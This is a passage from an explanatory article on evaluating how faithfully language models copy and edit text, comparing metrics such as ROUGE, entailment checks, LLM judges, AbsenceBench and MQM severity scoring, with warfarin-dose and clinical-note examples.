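| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% |

The result is more surprising because tools gave the models an advantage with distractors. Models with tools saw only a list of file names and opened about a fifth of the distractors, while models without tools had every distractor file in their prompt.

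The most popular criticism on Hacker News was that the tools were too basic because they lacked a command to replace or insert a particular phrase, which many coding agents have. A model could do this by writing a Python program, but otherwise it had to rewrite the whole file, with the same risk of errors as before. One developer of coding tools replied that replacing phrases might be no more accurate than rewriting a file. Others pointed out that many office workers paste documents into a chat, which is closer to the test without tools.

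The table partly supports the critics. The two models that used code most often lost about three points with tools, while the two that used it least lost eight or nine. Four models are too few to show that using code caused this difference, since the models that used more code were also stronger in general. Still, Laban gave VentureBeat a similar explanation, saying that models can't yet write reliable programs on the fly for so many file formats, so they rewrite whole files instead. He recommends specialized tools, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger.

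The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment can show. Laban and colleagues left out edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and tools help most with those edits. The experiment is good evidence that giving a model general file tools doesn't make complex edits safe, but we can learn little from it about copying a known passage from one file to another. Rerunning the benchmark with a command for replacing phrases would show how much of the loss comes from rewriting files.

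### Deletion or corruption?

The researchers also divided the damage into deletion, where content disappears, and corruption, where it is present but wrong. Corruption may be harder for users to notice, because a document with altered entries can look fine, while one that has lost a third of its entries looks shorter.

Their method compares the number of elements in the two documents. Let n be the number in the original, m the number in the reconstruction and s the similarity score. Then:

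coverage = m/n, or 1 if m is larger than n

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

The two parts add up to the total loss, 1 − s. The researchers applied this split to the 38 domains where counting elements made sense.

The method never checks which elements survived. Suppose a recipe consists only of ten ingredients, and its score is the share of them that come back correct. The formula then gives these results:

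| Change | Ingredients returned | Score | Deletion | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disappears | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One has the wrong quantity | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One disappears and an invented one appears | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Two disappear and an invented one appears | 9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An invented one appears | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a model drops the salt and invents a teaspoon of cinnamon, the formula measures no deletion, because there are still ten ingredients. Aligning the two lists would show one omission and one addition. Additions have no category of their own, so when nothing else is wrong, an invented ingredient is either missed, as in the last row, or counted as corruption if the scorer penalizes extra items.

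The formula can also overstate deletion. If a formatting error prevents the parser from recognizing an entry, the count falls even though the text is still there.

By this measure, deletion accounts for 70% to 73% of the loss for weak models such as GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Offsetting additions alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

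A second analysis found a difference in the same direction, but a much smaller one. The researchers labeled individual failures with one of 11 causes and counted lost content and cut-off files as deletion. Deletion made up 43% of failures for GPT 4o and 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Both figures for GPT 4o can be right, because the formula measures how many points a model lost and the labels measure how often it failed. A file that breaks off halfway is a single failure, but it can lower the score more than many altered entries.

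Weaker models therefore lose most of their points through deletion, while frontier models mostly corrupt content. Judging by the labels, corruption is probably more frequent than deletion even for GPT 4o. The corruption label includes invented content, duplicated passages, arithmetic errors and changes of order. In the terms used for verbatim tasks, some of these are additions and others are substitutions, so the corruption figure doesn't measure how often a model adds something unauthorized.

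The existing data would support a better breakdown, because the parsers already produce lists of elements. A program could pair each ingredient in the original with the ingredient of the same name in the reconstruction. Unpaired original ingredients would count as omissions, unpaired new ones as additions, and pairs with different quantities as substitutions, so the salt and the cinnamon would no longer cancel out. Renamed ingredients would need a rule, since "coriander" and "cilantro" are the same herb.

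## Faithfulness metrics on text that should not change

DELEGATE-52 needed a separate parser for each of its 52 domains. Researchers who evaluate summaries avoid that work by using faithfulness metrics, which automatically score how well an output agrees with its source. These metrics run on almost any text, so it would be convenient if they also worked for copies and edits.

The warfarin outputs make a simple test, but they need a fifth case. In none of the four does a large part of the text disappear while the rest stays true. Output E stops at the semicolon:

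"Take 5 mg of warfarin daily."

It keeps 6 of the 13 words. Everything in it is correct, but the patient's record no longer contains the maximum dose.

### Word overlap

ROUGE, the standard overlap metric for summaries, counts the words that an output shares with a reference text. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, so it falls when the output omits something. Precision is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, so it falls when the output adds something. Many programs combine the two into one number:

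F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a summary, the reference is normally another summary written by a person. For a copy, the source itself can be the reference. ROUGE programs usually ignore punctuation, which gives these scores:

| Output | Change | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | adds "Consult your doctor." | 13/13 | 13/16 | 89.7% |
| B | drops "not" | 12/13 | 12/12 | 96.0% |
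| C | has "50 mg" for "5 mg" | 12/13 | 12/13 | 92.3% |
| D | has a comma for the semicolon | 13/13 | 13/13 | 100% |
| E | drops the maximum dose | 6/13 | 6/6 | 63.2% |

F1 ranks the sensible advice in A below both the tenfold overdose in C and the missing "not" in B. Reporting recall and precision separately is more informative. In B and E, precision is perfect and recall is not, so the output only lost words. The scores for C are ambiguous, because an output that dropped one word and added an unrelated one elsewhere would get the same two scores.

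ROUGE has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words two texts share in any order, ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words they share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The choice matters if a model copies "Take 5 mg of warfarin daily; do not exceed 10 mg per day" but swaps the two doses. ROUGE-1 gives this copy a perfect score, while ROUGE-2 gives it 10/12 and ROUGE-L gives it 11/13.

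ROUGE has a poor reputation as a measure of faithfulness. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites an earlier study by Maynez and colleagues, in which over 30% of generated summaries contained invented content and ROUGE scores did not correlate with faithfulness. One problem is that a good summary can use different words from the reference summary. This does not apply to verbatim tasks, where different words are errors. But even in these tasks, an output can share nearly all its words with the source and still get a drug dose wrong. Dropping one "not" from a 2,000-word medical record lowers recall only to 99.95%.

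### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the source's vector u and the output's vector v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

All five warfarin outputs concern a daily dose of the same drug, so they would probably all score high. Swapping the source and the output also doesn't change the score, so it cannot distinguish an addition from an omission.

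*Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an embedding model trained to respond to facts and ignore style. One test used 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the original article. Before this training, the model's scores correlated weakly with the ratings (0.21), and afterward the correlation was almost zero (0.02). This is probably because the training rewarded texts that kept nearly all the facts, so the model gave low scores to good summaries that left some out. A copy should keep all the facts, so this result doesn't show that the model would fail on copies, but testing that would require copies.

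### Entailment and question-answering checks

An entailment model reads two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses one called MiniCheck, which compares each sentence of a summary with the whole source and labels it supported or unsupported. The score is then:

faithfulness = supported sentences in the output / all sentences in the output

If the entailment model makes no mistakes, output A scores 50%, because the source supports the dosing instruction but not the advice to consult a doctor. B and C score 0%, and D scores 100%. This ranking is much better than ROUGE's because the two dangerous outputs come last.

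However, the ranking depends on the unit. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) splits each sentence into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each) and averages their scores. B and C each contain one true and one false fact, so they would rise to 50%, while A would get 67%.

Output E scores 100% with either unit. Faithfulness is a form of precision and does not measure recall. Its denominator contains only statements from the output, so missing text cannot lower the score. A model could copy half of a contract, stop at the end of a sentence and still score 100%.

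*TrueBrief* (2026) reports the same problem with summaries. Faithfulness scores fell as responses got longer, and very short summaries could score high even if they contained too little to be useful. The researchers therefore scored completeness separately and averaged it with faithfulness.

Penalizing additions but not omissions makes sense for summaries, which have to leave things out. A metric that penalized every omission would give its best score to a summary as long as the source, which would be the right result in a verbatim task.

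Entailment checks catch omissions that make the remaining text false, such as dropping "not" or shortening "Stop taking warfarin if you notice bleeding" to "Stop taking warfarin". They miss omissions that leave the rest true, as well as most rewording. For example, Perplexity's "drastic pay reductions" would probably pass as faithful to the union leader's "savage pay cuts", although it is a misquotation.

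A question-answering check generates questions, answers each one from both texts and compares the answers. One example is QuestEval, which *SCOPE* (2025) uses to evaluate summaries. The result depends on which text the questions come from. Output E passes a question about its own content, such as how much warfarin to take each day, but fails a question from the source about the maximum dose, which it omits.

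Whether the comparison catches an error also depends on how the questions are worded. If the question is "What is the maximum dose?", a program might answer "10 mg" from both the source and output B, and miss the dropped "not". The question "May the patient take more than 10 mg a day?" would reveal the error, but there is no guarantee that the program will generate it.

### Checking in reverse

The obvious remedy is to run the entailment check in the other direction. A program breaks the source into facts and tests whether the output supports each one:

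coverage = source facts that the output supports / all source facts

*SCOPE* uses this kind of check to find omissions in text generated from structured data. Output E supports one of the source's two facts, so its coverage is 50%. Extra text cannot lower coverage, so Output A still scores 100%. An evaluator therefore also needs to check whether the source supports everything in the output.

The reverse check's accuracy depends on its entailment model. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested several ways of finding omissions on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary left out a particular fact that the other included but kept everything else. Methods were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random summary with the omission as more likely to have an omission than a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Reverse entailment scored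 0.640, the best of the existing methods tested, and exact matching scored 0.512.

These results don't apply directly to copies. Exact matching does badly on summaries because summaries usually reword facts. In a copy, a fact should appear in its original words, so a simple search would find it.

Their own method changes the source and leaves the summary alone. For example, it replaces "three quarters" in the source with "two thirds" and measures how much less probable the summary becomes to a language model. If ℓ is the average log probability of the summary's tokens, S the summary, X the source and X′ the altered source, the drop is:

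Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. Averaging over up to three replacements per fact gave AUROCs between 0.764 and 0.825 across four models.

The score also changed when the researchers merely reworded the fact in the source. After they corrected for this, AUROC for the one-replacement version fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624, no better than reverse entailment. The method therefore partly measures shared wording. That would be less of a fault in a verbatim task, but an alignment measures shared wording directly and takes far less computation.

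### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as the judge, taking the source and the output in a prompt and returning a verdict or a score. This is the most flexible method because the prompt can include the specification, such as an instruction to ignore the style of quotation marks but report every changed number. A current model would almost certainly find all five warfarin errors if instructed to compare the texts strictly. Long documents are harder to judge, and models are much better at detecting wrong statements in them than missing ones.

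The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that AI systems write from transcripts of medical consultations. They repaired a set of notes and checked them against the transcripts, then made flawed versions with one error each. The main test had 293 omissions and 202 additions or alterations.

The researchers tested eight judge designs, which differed in three ways: whether the prompt mentioned completeness as well as faithfulness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each pair of notes, one correct and one flawed, they checked whether the judge rated the flawed note lower. A coin flip would score 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations, and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Telling the judge to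 look for missing information raised the omission score by only 0.04 to 0.08.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. Judges that gave verdicts and were told to check completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also flagged 32% of the correct notes.

The judges were GPT models that had to answer without extended reasoning, so these figures may understate what a judge can do with it. When Fox and colleagues repeated two designs with a Gemini model, the gap remained, with scores of about 0.95 for additions and alterations but 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

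The reverse check, in which models list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, helped more than any change to the judge's instructions. When Fox and colleagues ran it as a series of separate prompts, it caught 24.6% of omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt that described the whole procedure caught 36.9% of omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes.

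Both versions failed when the missing fact appeared somewhere else in the note. Such repetition is common in medical notes, where 574 of the 1,791 facts that the researchers mapped (32%) appeared more than once. A doctor may not mind losing one of two mentions, but in a verbatim task a missing passage is an error even if another passage repeats its content. For example, a contract might state a payment deadline in both its summary of terms and its payment clause. If a model drops the sentence from the clause, a check for missing facts will find the deadline in the summary and report no error.

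A higher detection rate can also be misleading. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on lists of acceptable answers with some entries deleted or wrong ones added. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the deletions. With a 72-billion-parameter model the ratio fell to 2.3, mostly because the model proposed more additions of every kind. Its false additions to complete lists rose from 1.1 to 5.46 per list, and it still recovered only 37.5% of the entries missing from incomplete ones. Tests of how well a judge detects omissions should therefore include some perfect copies.

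The table below shows which of the five warfarin errors each method should detect, assuming that the models it relies on make no mistakes.

| Method | A: extra advice | B: no "not" | C: 50 mg | D: comma | E: no maximum dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE recall | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ROUGE precision | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Embedding similarity | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
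| Entailment (output checked against source) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reverse entailment (source checked against output) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Questions from the output | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Questions from the source | No | Perhaps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model as judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | If told to | Yes, but less reliably in long texts |

A word-by-word alignment that keeps punctuation detects all five changes. Checking entailment in both directions could help show which ones alter the meaning, since the comma change passes this check but the wrong dose fails it.

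### AbsenceBench

The judges in the medical study had to work out what a note should contain. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a much simpler task. Models receive a complete document and a copy with lines missing, and must list exactly the missing lines.

The benchmark has 4,302 items of three kinds: poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. A program removed about 10% of the lines. In the code, it removed only changed lines that appeared once, so that each answer was unambiguous. The original and the copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens.

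The score is F1, where precision is the share of listed lines that were missing and recall is the share of missing lines that the model listed. Recall alone would give a perfect score to a model that repeated the whole original. The table shows the two best of the 14 models and three others.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
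| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Three of the models also took a version of the test in which the program inserted lines. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Some of this gap comes from the inserted lines, which were from Harry Potter and must have been conspicuous in a computer program.

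Fu and colleagues suggest that deleted lines are harder to detect than inserted ones because attention can retrieve an inserted line from the copy, but a deleted line leaves nothing there to retrieve. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the markers also reveal where every gap is and so would probably have raised scores whatever the cause.

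In a further experiment, the researchers varied the removal rate between 0% and 50%, and models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. They guess that neighboring lines often disappear together at high rates, so a model can recite a whole stretch of the original without interruption. If the pattern holds at very low rates, models will be worst at checking almost perfect copies, which users are most likely to trust.

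Newer models still have trouble with the task. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on contracts, code changes and math problems, and describes performance on deleted lines as "far from ceiling". Models found inserted lines more easily, even though the researchers had written them to match each kind of document, so conspicuous insertions cannot explain the whole gap. GPT-5.2 did best in most settings. Extended reasoning improved its scores on contracts but mostly did not help Gemini.

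Tong and colleagues also inserted stray spaces inside words, as poor text extraction from a PDF can do. All three models did worst on the contracts when a moderate share of the gaps between letters had spaces, and partly recovered when nearly every letter stood alone. A model comparing a scanned contract with a clean copy may therefore do worse than these tests on clean text suggest.

The leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original 14 models, and there seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Those scores would matter less for a verbatim task than for a summary, because a simple program can solve the whole benchmark, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that can run programs could use one.

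### Generic measures on edited documents

A simple program is less useful when an edit may legitimately change a document's wording or order. Laban and colleagues tested whether generic measures could have replaced their parsers in such cases. They scored 9,851 reconstructed documents from DELEGATE-52, sampled across all domains and score levels, with eight measures: ROUGE-L, a character-level measure, three embedding models, two judges, and BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens.

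They then compared each measure's ranking of the documents with the ranking from the parsers, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A GPT 5.4 judge had the highest correlation, 0.634, and BERTScore had the lowest, 0.413.

The researchers repeated the comparison on about 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original's, which excludes files that break off early. The judge's correlation fell to 0.474. The correlation was about 0.40 for ROUGE-L and the character-level measure, and 0.284 for BERTScore, probably because BERTScore reads only the first 512 tokens of a document.

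The square of the correlation gives the share of variance in one ranking that the other accounts for. For documents close to the original length, the judge's correlation of 0.474 accounts for about 22% of the variance in the parser-based scores. Over the whole sample, the judge captured about 40%, so the claim that generic measures capture at most 25% is true only of documents close to the original length. The lower figure is still more relevant, because a user can spot a truncated file without any metric.

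ROUGE-L and the character-level measure often scored documents too low because they penalized changes that left the content intact, while the embeddings and the judges often gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

This comparison treats the parsers' scores as the truth, but they measure only whether the content is the same. For a contract that had to keep its exact text, ROUGE-L's penalty for harmless rewording would be correct. The judges' leniency is more worrying because a wrong quantity is an error under any reasonable specification. Laban and colleagues also estimate that judging, at about $4 per 1,000 judgments, would have doubled the cost of the experiment.

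### Near-verbatim matching

Researchers who study memorization have a related problem. They want to measure how much of its training text a model can reproduce, and a few small errors shouldn't make a nearly perfect reproduction count as a failure.

For short passages, researchers can limit the number of edits allowed. In a typical test, they give a model the start of a passage and examine the next 50 tokens it generates. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a continuation as near-verbatim if it is within a set distance of the original, such as five tokens. Of the Wikipedia passages tested, 1.42% were extractable from the model OLMo 2 32B with exact matching and 2.57% with near-verbatim matching.

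Faithfulness metrics for text that should not change use two measures of distance, edit distance and Hamming distance. Hamming distance compares the texts position by position and counts the mismatches, so it suits substitutions but greatly exaggerates omissions. For example, if an output drops "not" with six positions left to compare, every later word moves up one place and all six positions count as wrong.

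A limit on edits is also too coarse for verbatim tasks. Outputs A to D are all within five word edits of the source, so all four would count as successful copies. That tolerance is reasonable for measuring memorization, because a model that recites a page of a novel but omits one "not" has still memorized the page.

A fixed limit doesn't work for a whole book, where small slips add up. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, instead look for long matching passages:

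1. A program splits both texts into words and finds the longest run of words that they share. It then repeats the search in the text on either side of that run, and so on.
2. It joins neighboring runs if the gap between them is at most two words in both texts and the two gaps differ in length by no more than one word.
3. It discards every block with fewer than 20 matched words.
4. It joins the remaining blocks again, now allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ by no more than three, and discards blocks with fewer than 100 matched words.

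If m is the number of matched words in the blocks that remain, the scores are:

near-verbatim recall = m / words in the book

missing = words in the book − m

additional = words in the output − m

By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book in one run.

The method tolerates small differences inside a passage but doesn't count the words in the gaps as matched. Suppose a model copies a 500-word medical record correctly except for dropping the "not" from the warfarin instruction in the middle. Near-verbatim recall is 499/500, or 99.8%, with one word missing and none additional. If the model instead writes "50 mg" for "5 mg", recall is the same, but one word is missing and one is additional. The counts of missing and additional words therefore help separate omissions from substitutions, but they don't show how serious either error is.

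The length limits produce misleadingly low scores for short texts and for copies with scattered errors. A perfect copy of the warfarin instruction on its own scores 0%, because step 3 discards a match of only 13 words. A 180-word text also scores 0% if a model copies every word correctly but inserts a five-word remark in the middle. The remark is too long for the program to join the two halves, and each half has only 90 words, so the program discards both. All 180 correct words then count as missing, and the whole output counts as additional.

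Ahmed and colleagues chose these limits to be sure that a match came from memory, since a short run of shared words can be a coincidence, and they accepted missing some real matches as a result. In a copying test, the model is given the source, so nobody needs to prove where the words came from. A benchmark could therefore keep the matching step and the two counts but remove the limits or set them much lower. Like edit distance, the matching usually counts a clause in the wrong place as both missing and added, so the benchmark would still need a separate search for moved passages.

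## Severity levels and error scores

Dropping "not" and dropping "the" each count as one missing word, so someone has to judge how much each change matters. In MQM, evaluators record this judgment as a severity level, which software turns into a score.

### From marked errors to a score

Each severity level has a multiplier, and each error type can have a weight. W3C's quality score subtracts the penalty points per word from a perfect score:

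penalty total = the sum, over all errors, of severity multiplier × error type weight

quality score = 100 × (1 − penalty total / number of words)

*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives default severity multipliers of 0 for neutral, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. Neutral is for changes the evaluator would merely prefer. The error type weights are all 1 unless a project changes them, for instance to make accuracy count for more in legal texts. The word count usually comes from the source text.

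Machine translation researchers often use the weights that Freitag and colleagues chose:

| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Non-translation | 25 |

Minor and major have their usual meanings, except that an error in a prominent place can also count as major. "Non-translation" applies to a segment too garbled for the evaluator to pick out separate errors, and the scheme has no critical level.

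The next table applies W3C's formula, with these weights, to the five warfarin outputs. The last column assumes that the instruction is part of a 1,300-word record that the model otherwise copied perfectly.

| Output | Change | Severity | Points | Score alone | Score in the long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | adds "Consult your doctor." | Minor | 1 | 92.3 | 99.9 |
| B | drops "not" | Major | 5 | 61.5 | 99.6 |
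| C | has "50 mg" for "5 mg" | Major | 5 | 61.5 | 99.6 |
| D | has a comma for the semicolon | Minor punctuation | 0.1 | 99.2 | 99.99 |
| E | drops the maximum dose | Major | 5 | 61.5 | 99.6 |

The severities are debatable, especially for A, but they rank the outputs far better than edit distance does. The comma gets almost no penalty, the harmless advice gets a small one, and the three dangerous outputs tie for last.

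An evaluator would probably mark B as critical. With the default multipliers, it would then have 25 penalty points for 13 words and a score of −92.3. The translation management program translate5 raises negative scores to zero, so any text of 25 words or fewer with a critical error scores zero.

### Where the weights come from

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of translation systems stable and telling the systems apart. This is a good reason to use 5 in a competition between systems, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. An earlier version of MQM recommended weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors.

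The choice of severity weights can change which model scores worse. Suppose one model makes six minor errors in a document, at 1 point each, and another makes one major error. The first model has the worse score if a major error counts for 5 points, but the second does if it counts for 10.

Punctuation made up 20.3% of the errors that evaluators marked in English–German translations but, because of its low weight, only about 1.6% of the machine translation systems' penalty points. Freitag and colleagues justified the low weight by saying that these errors don't change the meaning and that a program can easily correct them. A punctuation error that does change the meaning, such as the missing comma in "Let's eat grandma", receives the full 5 points.

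That reasoning works for output D, but curly quotation marks that stop a Python program from running should count as a major or critical error. An evaluator of verbatim tasks therefore has to grade a change by its effect on the particular kind of text rather than give all punctuation a fixed weight.

Researchers can also set the weights by fitting them to people's decisions. Lommel and colleagues describe an organization whose evaluators had marked errors and separately decided whether each translation was acceptable. The organization calculated how many errors, on average, made a translation unacceptable. It then tried several sets of weights, chose the set that came closest to this limit and tested it on new translations. Researchers could do the same for verbatim tasks by asking pharmacists which flawed copies of a prescription they would accept. They would have to repeat this for contracts,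 because lawyers care about different errors.

### Dilution by length

The missing "not" puts the patient in the same danger in both texts. But it lowers the score by 38.5 points in the 13-word instruction and by only 0.4 points in the 1,300-word record, because the formula divides the penalty by the length of the text.

Dividing penalty points by length makes sense for comparing models, since one major error per 1,300 words is much better than one per 13, but it makes much less sense for deciding whether a particular document is safe to use. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, a translation needs a score of 99 to pass, which allows one penalty point per 100 words. A text of at least 500 words would then pass with one major error, and a text of at least 2,500 words would pass with one critical error.

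Lommel and colleagues also present a calibrated score. The project decides how many penalty points per 1,000 words it will accept, and links that limit to a pass mark that people find natural, such as 90:

calibrated score = 100 − points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) / acceptable points per 1,000 words

In the example of a strict customer for legal translation, the limit is 5 points per 1,000 words. The record without "not" has 3.85 points per 1,000 words, so with a pass mark of 90 it scores 92.3 and passes. Calibration makes scores easier to read and compare, but it does not change which texts pass at a given limit. Calibration also cannot express a limit of zero, which is the right limit for an API key, because the formula would divide by zero.

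Freitag and colleagues add up the points in each segment and average the segments, instead of dividing by the number of words. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Averaging still dilutes serious errors. If the long record has 100 segments and the only error is the missing "not", the average is 0.05.

The limit of five errors per segment makes the penalty for the same errors depend on how the text is divided. Suppose one segment lists 20 drug doses and a model gets all of them wrong. The limit reduces the penalty for these 20 major errors from 100 points to 25, the same as for five wrong doses. Splitting the list into 20 segments would raise the penalty back to 100.

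The length of an error does not affect its penalty in either scheme. Freitag and colleagues considered length of little use once the evaluator had recorded type and severity. But an evaluator who marks a missing paragraph as one major error deducts only 5 points, the same as for a missing "not". For verbatim tasks, the amount of missing text is worth reporting because someone has to restore it.

### Errors that make the whole output useless

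Suppose a model copies a 1,000-word configuration file and gets one character of an API key wrong. If this counts as a major error, the file scores 99.5, but the program that reads it cannot connect to the service. The formula is based on damage growing in proportion to the number of errors, but one wrong character makes the whole key useless.

Many translation quality systems fail any text that contains a critical error, whatever its score. This prevents the errors that matter most from being diluted in the score, but someone has to decide which errors are critical. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because its definition often depends on the context. They thought evaluators of general translations would find it hard to separate critical errors from major ones.

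This objection is weaker for verbatim tasks, where the specification can list critical content in advance, such as every character of a key, every number and negation in a dosing instruction, and the names of the parties to a contract. A program could then find many critical errors without an evaluator. It would still miss errors in content the list omits, such as a change from "daily" to "hourly", which is as dangerous as a changed number.

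Like exact match, a rule that fails the whole document hides how bad the document is. A benchmark could first report the share of documents with a critical error and then the number of errors at each severity level, so readers who disagree with the weights could apply their own.

### Separate rates for additions and omissions

A change in the denominator can change an error score even if the number of errors stays the same. Popović and Belz (2022), in *Reporting Scores and Agreement for Error Annotation Tasks*, studied this with machine translations of English reviews into Croatian. Their evaluators marked an omission by inserting "XX" into the translation, and the program counted the "XX" as a word. One translation had five units, four words and a comma. Three evaluators each marked two errors in it, for an error rate of 40%. A fourth also marked two errors, but one was an omission, so the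 added "XX" raised the count to six units and lowered the error rate to 33.3%.

Popović and Belz also calculated each error type as a share of all errors. This shows which type is most common, but it is a poor way to compare models. If a model's only error in a thousand pages is one missing word, omissions make up 100% of its errors.

For verbatim tasks, it is clearer to give additions and omissions a denominator each:

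addition rate = added words / words in the output

omission rate = omitted words / words in the source

Neither rate can exceed 100%, because a model cannot add more words than it writes or omit more than the source contains. Output A has an addition rate of 3/16, or 18.8%, and an omission rate of zero. Output E has an omission rate of 7/13, or 53.8%, and no additions. Qwen3.5's copy of 300 b's, which was far too long, had a character error rate of over 26,000% but has an addition rate of 99.6%. One such output therefore can no longer dominate a benchmark's average. Substitutions need a third rate, which can use the number of words in the source as its denominator.

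These rates measure how much text is wrong, not how serious the errors are, so a benchmark should also report how many additions and omissions were major or critical. Researchers who study AI-written medical notes already report results in a similar way.

### Severity in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) examined 450 notes on medical consultations. The notes came from 18 experiments, most of which compared prompts for GPT-4, and each experiment used 25 transcripts. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

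| Error | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (16.7%) |

"Hallucination" here includes contradictions as well as additions. In 30% of cases the note contradicted a relevant fact, which in a copy would be a substitution or a missing "not".

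Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to harm patients. This is true of an individual error, but major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations, with averages of 0.64 and 0.19 per note. A hospital deciding which problem to fix first should look at these totals as well as the percentages.

The 3.45% also understates how often relevant information was omitted. Its denominator includes every sentence of the conversation, even greetings and small talk that no doctor would write down. A verbatim task doesn't have this problem, because every sentence of the source passage belongs in the output.

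Translation evaluators found that omissions were more often major than additions, the opposite of the clinical pattern. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, 13.4% of omissions were major, compared with 6.7% of additions. For Chinese–English, the figures were 61.3% and 40.2%. A likely reason is that a medical note is a summary, so many of its omissions are trivial, while a translation should leave nothing out. Copying should also leave nothing out, so the clinical results are a poor reason to give omissions a lower weight in verbatim tasks.

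Asgari and colleagues graded the major errors a second time, with a method based on safety checks for medical devices. They rated the worst likely consequence on a five-level scale, from a minor injury with a quick recovery to the deaths of several patients. They separately rated how often the error occurred, from under 1% of notes to over 90%, and combined the two ratings into a risk level. Because each kind of error gets its own risk level, a single deadly error is less likely to be overlooked among hundreds of harmless ones than it is in an MQM score.

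GPT-4 is now an old model, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product drafts clinical notes. Later studies have also found errors. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* tested several commercial systems with a measure of error severity called the Impact Score, and every system produced imperfect summaries.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tests something closer to extraction, in which an AI system watched simulated interviews about patients' medicines and filled in a record. It got 46 of 2,160 items (2%) wrong, with 36 incorrect entries and 10 omissions. It recorded nine wrong dates of birth, and once wrote that a patient with a prawn allergy had no known allergies. These mistakes count equally in the error rate, although missing the allergy could be fatal.

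Few medical studies grade the harm from errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies on medical summaries, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, and differences in definitions and tasks probably explain part of that range.

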